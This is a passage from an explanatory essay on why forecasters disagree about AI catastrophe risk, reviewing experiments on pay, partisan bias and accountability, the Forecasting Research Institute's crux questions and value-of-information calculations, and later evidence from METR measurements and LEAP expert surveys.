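They also argue that effort and knowledge are partial substitutes, and estimate that one session of experience with a task improves performance about as much as doubling or tripling the pay. An experiment that lasts an hour or two can show only how people use the skills they already have, so it may understate the effect of incentives over years, when people have time to study, practise or seek advice. For example, someone whose career depended on forecasting AI risk well might spend a year learning how the systems work.

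The review is limited because Camerer and Hogarth included only the studies they knew of and recent ones from four economics journals, and they counted results instead of pooling them. Several small experiments can each miss an effect that would show up in their pooled results.

### A month's income for a right answer

Most earlier experiments on reasoning errors had compared no payment with a small one. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) added a very large one. The participants were 1,236 university students in Nairobi with a median monthly income of about $120, so a research budget could cover bonuses worth more than a month's income. Every student first answered two questions for no bonus. The researchers then randomly assigned sessions to a bonus of about $1.30 or about $130 for a correct answer to two questions of another kind.

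Some of the questions tested whether people take account of how common something is. One said that 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, that the test detects 80% of cancers, and that it wrongly gives a positive result to 9.6% of healthy women. It then asked how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer. The answer is:

(1% × 80%) / (1% × 80% + 99% × 9.6%) ≈ 7.8%

People usually say something much higher, because they neglect the 1%. Other questions used a well-known logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule, and trick questions such as the price of a ball when a bat and ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more. (The tempting answer is 10 and the right answer is 5.)

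| Task | Average time, $1.30 → $130 | Correct, $1.30 → $130 |
|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | 157 → 213 seconds | 38% → 48% |
| How common, stated in percentages | 303 → 445 seconds | 11% → 8% |
| How common, stated in numbers of people | 369 → 560 seconds | 25% → 33% |
| Card puzzle, abstract version | 175 → 227 seconds | 19% → 14% |
| Card puzzle, about checking ages in a bar | 106 → 135 seconds | 59% → 62% |

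The students spent about 39% longer per question for the large bonus, a statistically significant increase in every task. Their accuracy improved significantly only on the trick questions. The experiment was large enough to rule out gains of more than three or four percentage points on the two abstract tasks, but on the more intuitive versions the true gain could have been as large as 14 to 18 points.

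Enke and colleagues think the trick questions differ from the other problems because anyone who pauses can see that the tempting answer is wrong. The other problems require "the right way of looking at the problem", which people don't find just by trying harder. Across all the tasks, spending an extra minute was associated with only about one more percentage point of accuracy.

Payment therefore seems to increase effort more reliably than accuracy, but this experiment supports that only for very large sums, because the students spent no longer on questions with the ordinary bonus than on questions with none. In other studies, by contrast, a few cents tripled the number of nouns people remembered.

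Enke and colleagues asked 68 researchers and economics students to predict the results. On average, they overestimated the effect of the bonuses, expecting performance to rise by about 25% with the ordinary bonus and by another 25% with the large one. The stakes explanation of the AI risk debates rests partly on the same intuition that people perform better when more is at stake.

Another task tested anchoring, the influence of an irrelevant number on a later estimate. The students derived a number near 20 or near 80 from their phone number and year of birth, then estimated quantities such as how many minutes light takes to reach Jupiter from the Sun. Those with the high number gave answers about 30 points higher, and the large bonus did not reduce this gap. If the XPT's list of earlier estimates anchored participants' forecasts, a bigger prize would probably not have prevented this.

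The results apply only partly to AI risk. Superforecasters are much better than most people at accounting for how common things are, and they had months rather than minutes to think. But the two camps disagreed about how to approach the problem, and it is hard to see how a prize would help anyone work out which approach was right.

The larger bonus also did not make the Nairobi students less confident. On the questions about how common something is, which most of them got wrong, they rated their confidence at about 5.3 out of 7 with either bonus. People who are sure of an answer have little reason to reconsider it, even for more money.

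### Revising a belief or ceasing to cheer

People sometimes give answers they would not stand by if money were at stake. Camerer and Hogarth describe a study in which 31% of people said they would buy a product such as a juicer or a calculator, but only 9% did when they had to pay. Political scientists have asked whether people also do this when answering factual questions. In American surveys, supporters of the president's party report a better economy than opponents do, even on matters of record such as unemployment.

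Prior, Sood and Khanna's *You Cannot be Serious* (2015) tested this in two nationally representative surveys, in 2004 and 2008. Each asked five factual questions, on subjects such as the unemployment rate and the share of people without health insurance. The researchers randomly offered some people $1 (in 2004) or $2 (in 2008) for each correct answer. They measured bias as the share of errors that made a person's own party look better minus the share that made it look worse.

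| Answers from people who identified with a party | No payment | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that flattered their party | 39.6% | 34.8% |
| Correct | 32.3% | 36.5% |
| Errors in the other direction | 28.1% | 28.7% |
| Bias | 11.5 points | 6.1 points |

Payment cut the bias by almost half. In 2008, a third group got no money but read a message saying that the questions had right and wrong answers and that it was "really important" to answer accurately. Their bias was 3.4 points, compared with 3.8 for the paid group and 9.9 for people who got neither. The samples were too small to show that the message and the money worked equally well, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to call a result significant. Still, the message worked in the expected direction and cost almost nothing.

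Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) found similar results in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*. According to Prior and colleagues, paying for correct answers reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans by slightly more than half. In a second experiment, Bullock and colleagues also paid people for answering "don't know", and the gap shrank further. Evidently, some people who had been giving their party's answer knew that they didn't know the correct one. A forecaster who must give a single probability cannot answer "don't know".

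Few of these people could have learned anything new before answering, since the 2004 survey gave them 60 seconds per question and the 2008 survey prompted them for an answer after 45. Some must have known the right answer but gave the one that favored their party. Others may not have known it and guessed by party, reasoning that unemployment must be high because a Republican was president, until the money made them think again. The second group did revise something, but it was a guess they had made seconds earlier.

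Cheering may also disguise what people learn from new evidence. Khanna and Sood (2017) showed people numerical data, asked which conclusion it supported, and offered some of them a small reward for answering correctly. Without the reward, some people gave the answer that suited their side even though they had worked out the correct one. People showed little bias in recalling the data.

On subjects other than AI risk, partisan gaps in stated beliefs are mostly sincere. Peterson and Iyengar (2022) offered Americans $0.25 or $1.00 per correct answer about COVID-19 in July 2020, and their beliefs changed little. In an earlier study, *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior* (2021), they let people look up information before answering political questions and found that some people made the gap look larger by giving answers that favored their party instead of what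 they believed.

If a few XPT participants chose their forecasts partly to show which side they were on, rewards for accuracy might have narrowed the gap without persuading anyone. But such signaling seems to explain little of the gap. Forecasting tournaments already ask for accuracy, mostly from people who take pride in it, and asking for accuracy seems to remove much of the signaling. Participants in both projects also wrote out their reasons at length, which people are less likely to do for views they don't hold.

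However, the 2008 appeal promised people that they would see how many answers they had got right, and nobody can promise that for predictions about 2100. Payment also reduced bias only among people who knew a good deal about politics, presumably because the others had no better answer to give. Participants in a debate about AI risk may have private doubts to admit, but none of them knows the correct date or probability of a catastrophe.

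Prior and colleagues also found signs that rewards work less well when a question reminds people of their side. When the survey mentioned President Bush, the effect of the rewards fell by about half, though this drop could be due to chance. FRI may have given its 2023 participants a similar reminder by dividing them into two camps.

### Having to justify a forecast

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) put more weight on embarrassment than on money. Psychologists use the term "accountability" for the expectation of having to justify one's judgments to others. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse.

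The effect of accountability depends heavily on timing. People tend to think more self-critically if they learn, before forming a view, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose opinions they don't know. They look for objections in advance because they can't tell which ones will come. In Tetlock's earlier experiments, people in this situation remembered the evidence in a legal case better and didn't give too much weight to what they read first. If people take a position before learning that they must explain it, they tend to put their effort into defending it. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's early work, likewise notes that accountability after a decision can strengthen biases.

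Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested a model of how people respond to being held accountable for their views. It predicts that people who have not yet committed themselves will simply move towards their audience's view if they know it, and will weigh the considerations for themselves if they don't. It also predicts that people who have already committed themselves will look for more support for what they said.

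Every XPT participant had committed to a forecast before the two camps argued with each other. Researchers need independent first forecasts to measure any change, but on Tetlock's model, having people commit first also tends to make them defend their positions. The 2023 participants were even more committed, since FRI had chosen them for positions they already held. Raising the social stakes at that point, for example by publishing everyone's forecasts under their real names, might have made them less willing to change their minds.

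People can be embarrassed by being wrong, but also by backing down in front of their own side. A distant deadline removes only the first risk, since colleagues can see a change of mind today. Superforecasters may find backing down less embarrassing, because they earned their reputations partly by revising their forecasts.

People may also feel accountable to the wrong audience. In *Do the Right Thing* (1999), professional staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. An AI safety researcher and a superforecaster answer to different colleagues, and each may find it easier to reject the other side's estimate in public than in private.

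Tetlock warned in an interview with Beck (2017) that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" make people more self-critical. He and Mellers made the same point about intelligence agencies in a 2011 National Academies volume, and called for field trials before anyone relied on accountability.

Accountability for reasoning, one of those forms, suits distant questions better than money does. Lerner and Tetlock found that holding people accountable for how they reached a judgment tends to help, while holding them accountable only for the outcome often has bad side effects. A panel can review someone's reasoning the same day, whereas a forecast about 2100 can't be checked until then. The panel could ask whether a forecaster had considered the main objections, used a sensible starting point and avoided contradicting themselves. This would have caught the inconsistency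 of the XPT participants who thought an event more likely by 2030 than by 2050. FRI did something similar in 2023 when it made paired participants summarise each other's views, though by then everyone had taken a side.

Neither of FRI's AI projects assigned stakes at random, so we can't tell from them what higher stakes would have done. An experiment could test this without waiting for 2100. The organisers would recruit people who have not yet thought much about AI risk and randomly assign them to three groups. They would tell the first group at the outset that they will have to explain their reasoning to a panel whose views they don't know. They would tell the second group this only after it had given a first forecast, and promise the third group anonymity throughout. Everyone would then read the best case against their own first forecast and forecast again. If fear of embarrassment makes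 people think harder about distant questions, the first group should respond most to the strength of the opposing case. If people mainly defend what they have already said, the second group should revise its forecasts less than the first, and perhaps less than the anonymous group.

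## Have events moved people whom argument did not?

More hours or a bigger prize will help forecasters only if further work can teach them something useful. That may not have been true of AI risk in 2023. The skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments and wanted to see real systems do dangerous things, which debate could not show them. If missing evidence was the problem, forecasts should change when the evidence arrives, with or without further debate.

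### What a piece of news would be worth

FRI looked for such evidence by searching for cruxes. Every two weeks, staff picked about 11 of the most promising ideas and turned them into questions for the ten-minute forecasts. Participants estimated the probability that an event would happen by 2030, and the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if it did. FRI used these answers and each participant's overall forecast of catastrophe to calculate their implied forecast if the event didn't happen.

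FRI then calculated each question's "value of information", which is how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. It used a logarithmic scale because Rosenberg and colleagues think that going from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than going from 15% to 18%. On this scale, the uncertainty in a forecast *p* is:

H(*p*) = −*p* × log(*p*) − (1 − *p*) × log(1 − *p*)

The value of a question is the expected fall in that uncertainty:

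H(risk now) − [chance of event × H(risk if it happens) + chance of no event × H(risk if it doesn't)]

Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and sees a 35% chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happens, their forecast would rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it would fall to 15.7%. On average, learning the answer would remove about 2% of their uncertainty about whether the catastrophe happens. Two percent was good by the project's standards. Even when FRI took each person's own best question, the median reduction was 5.3% for the concerned group and 9.5% for the skeptics.

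These are some of the questions, with each group's median answers:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
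| The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

(FRI took each median separately, so the figures in a row need not fit together.)

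Questions on some much-discussed topics, including faster economic growth and a legal requirement to test AI systems, had no informational value for the median person in either group. The wording of some questions may explain this. Both groups thought instrumental convergence mattered, but a question about whether four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate it also had no informational value. Ume, from the concerned group, thought such a demonstration would not be very difficult to produce.

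Each group's most valuable question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. A shift among alignment researchers would cut the concerned group's median forecast to 6% and leave the skeptics' median unchanged. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably not mere conformity, because people whose reasoning you trust have probably seen something important if they have changed their minds. But such a question does not identify any particular evidence, and if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds, the group's views may not change for a long time.

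The question about alignment researchers would probably also widen the gap between the camps. The concerned group thought it 80% likely that the researchers would not halve their estimates, and in that case its median forecast would rise while the skeptics' would stay the same.

### The best crux

FRI also calculated how much the answer to each question would narrow the gap between the two people in every pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, 121 pairs in all. The question of whether evaluators such as METR would find dangerous abilities would narrow the gap most for 49 pairs, more than any other question, counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together.

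The median pair was Blake, a skeptic who put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant who put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators found these abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they didn't, Yael would fall to 19.4% and Blake would barely move, narrowing it to about 19 points. Blake thought there was a 15% chance that evaluators would find the abilities, and Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance. FRI combined these into 22% and used that to weight the two outcomes.

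Rosenberg and colleagues give the resulting expected gap as 21.5 points, about 5% less than before. (The rounded figures above give 21.7 points.) The best crux the project found would therefore bring this pair closer together only if evaluators found nothing, by reassuring Yael.

The median skeptic would react more strongly than Blake, with a tenfold rise, but thought the finding very unlikely. James, another skeptic, doubted that it would mean much. He wrote that a model might only barely qualify and that a positive result would probably lead people to work harder on safety.

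The concerned participants also disagreed about which way they would move. Xander would have added ten points because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner. Zoe would have worried a little less because evaluations would have proved good enough to catch the problem. Riley could not say how the two effects would balance.

Comparing the two versions suggests that more thought affected some answers. The median skeptic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe given the finding rose from 0.25% in the ten-minute version to 1% in the one-hour version. The concerned group's estimate of the chance of such a finding fell from 40% to 25%. The extra 50 minutes may not be the cause, because the wording differed slightly and participants had been debating in the meantime. But a change like this would not show up in FRI's headline comparison of starting and final forecasts.

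The 5% figure limits how much of the disagreement missing evidence can explain, since participants did not expect any one event before 2030 to settle the dispute. The limit is not firm, though, because FRI asked about events one at a time, and several alarming ones in the same year might have a larger effect than their separate values suggest. Participants were also predicting their own reactions, which people may do badly. Rosenberg and colleagues also note that people may imagine the same event differently. Someone who expects AI to be safe may picture a model that meets the criteria only on a technicality, and then be much more alarmed by the actual event.

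### What has happened since

METR regularly measures how long a software task AI models can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. On 20 April 2026, the longest tasks that a model could complete 80% of the time took experts about an hour and a half. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, and the figure rose to three hours and six minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that this was already within the range that experts and superforecasters were predicting for the end of the year.

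Results like this concern skill at software tasks, so they do not settle whether AI can replicate and evade shutdown. People also disagree about what they imply. METR (2025) said it ran a pilot survey with FRI partly because people still disagreed about how to interpret its measurements. In the survey, eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted the consequences of several hypothetical results.

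AI has advanced most surprisingly in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize each. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

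The 2023 participants indicated, though, that this should hardly affect their forecasts of catastrophe. The median skeptic said that AI solving novel mathematical problems would mean a risk of 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the median concerned participant said it would mean a lower risk than otherwise. So even new and very surprising evidence can have little bearing on the disagreement. The two camps had broadly agreed that AI would become highly capable, but disagreed about what would follow.

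### Who was right about the near term

The XPT's short-run questions were an early chance for events to favour one camp. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 that had resolved by mid-2025, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, but as individuals they did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

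Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Language models did much better than forecast on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The experts had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores the models reached, compared with the superforecasters' 9%, 7% and 20%. Across these tests and the Mathematical Olympiad, the experts' probabilities averaged 24.6% and the superforecasters' averaged 9.7%.

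The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. They had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had said $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Both groups had also expected far more carbon dioxide to be captured from the air that year than the actual 0.01 million tonnes, and the experts' forecast was nearly twice the superforecasters'. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but this made them more accurate only on AI.

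How far the AI results should have moved a superforecaster depends partly on whether they count as separate surprises. Suppose a superforecaster thought in 2022 that there was a 10% chance the AI experts understood AI better. Giving the experts' 3% forecast of extinction a 10% weight and the superforecasters' 0.38% a 90% weight produces a combined forecast of 0.64%. Each AI result was between two and four times more likely on the experts' forecasts than on the superforecasters'. Four separate surprises of that size would together favour the experts by about 65 to 1, raising the combined forecast to 2.7%. But the four results mostly reflect one fact, that AI improved faster than expected. If they count as a single surprise of 3 to 1, the forecast rises only to about 1.0%.

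Even that assumes that whoever is right about AI's speed is also right about its danger, and the tournament's data give this little support. FRI found that participants' short-run accuracy had close to zero correlation with their forecasts of each of various long-term risks. This is a weak test because the accuracy score combines questions about AI with questions about hydrogen and bioweapons, and because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who always expected little to change would have scored well on those without knowing anything about AI. The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030.

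### Risk forecasts after 2023

FRI now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), roughly every month. Its 339 experts come from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

The panel's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The XPT used nearly the same threshold, which makes the two sets of expert medians tempting to compare:

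| Catastrophe caused by AI | XPT's AI experts, 2022 | LEAP experts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.35% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 5% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12% | 5% |

The 2026 medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The medians fell a lot over four years in which AI improved faster than experts had expected, but they could have fallen this much even if nobody had changed their mind, because the XPT and LEAP surveyed different people. About 30 AI experts answered the XPT's question, and the tournament's experts as a whole included many members of the effective altruism movement, who tend to worry more about AI. FRI recruited LEAP's experts more broadly. In the first row, the 2026 experts gave nearly the same risk for about half the remaining time, which implies a higher risk per year.

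Differences in definition can matter even more. In a survey reported by the University of Queensland (2026), experts rated 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk as more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes if nobody acts over the next five years. LEAP's figure is only 0.3% by 2030, but its threshold for catastrophe is roughly 800 million deaths, whereas the Queensland survey counted a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses or a global collapse of democracy.

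Forecasts of when AI will match humans pose the same problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061 in a 2018 report to 2047 in a 2023 survey. The paper leaves open whether researchers updated on the evidence or just kept placing the event 15 to 25 years ahead. It suggests that asking the same people repeatedly, as LEAP does, could help distinguish the two.

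LEAP has published one such comparison, about AI's impact rather than its danger. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists forecast where AI would stand in 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological importance, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups roughly halved in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17, without FRI asking them to debate.

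This is the best evidence that events can change minds that argument did not, but it has limits. About three quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their first answer. FRI publishes each survey's results, so some panelists may have moved towards figures they had read. And people can think AI more important without thinking it more dangerous. In the 2026 survey, 70% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts.

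Superforecasters as a group may also have brought forward their dates for AGI. Their median forecast in the 2022 XPT was a 20.5% chance of AGI by 2050, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with FRI. LEAP's superforecasters gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and a median date of 2047 if it arrives before 2100, which implies about a 40% chance by 2047. The comparison is imperfect because the XPT forecast depended on whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, while LEAP's depends on whether most panelists will agree that a system meets a detailed definition.

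The forecasts LEAP's experts made for different futures suggest that evidence could change their views on risk as well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if it can by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The second figure is close to the 12% from the XPT's AI experts. Experts and superforecasters were also fairly close on smaller disasters, with experts giving a 62% chance and superforecasters a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050.

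FRI also collects risk forecasts from AI models, which it can question as often as it likes. In September 2026, the median forecast of four leading models was 0.47% for an AI catastrophe by 2030 and 6% by 2050, with individual forecasts for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. When FRI told each model to assume faster progress over the next six months than it expected, the forecast for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Changes in these forecasts over time don't isolate the effect of news, because FRI always uses the highest-scoring models available, so the models change along with the evidence.

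None of this shows whether the people who argued in 2022 and 2023 have changed their forecasts of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute does not seem to have published a second set of answers from either group, and a few individuals' public statements would not show how the others' forecasts had changed. LEAP could at least start tracking its own members by repeating the risk questions from its ninth survey. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes its tenth survey, which covered AI's possible benefits instead.

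A better test would be to ask the original 22 people the same question again. FRI knows how far each of them expected to move if particular events happened, so it could compare those predictions with how far they actually moved.
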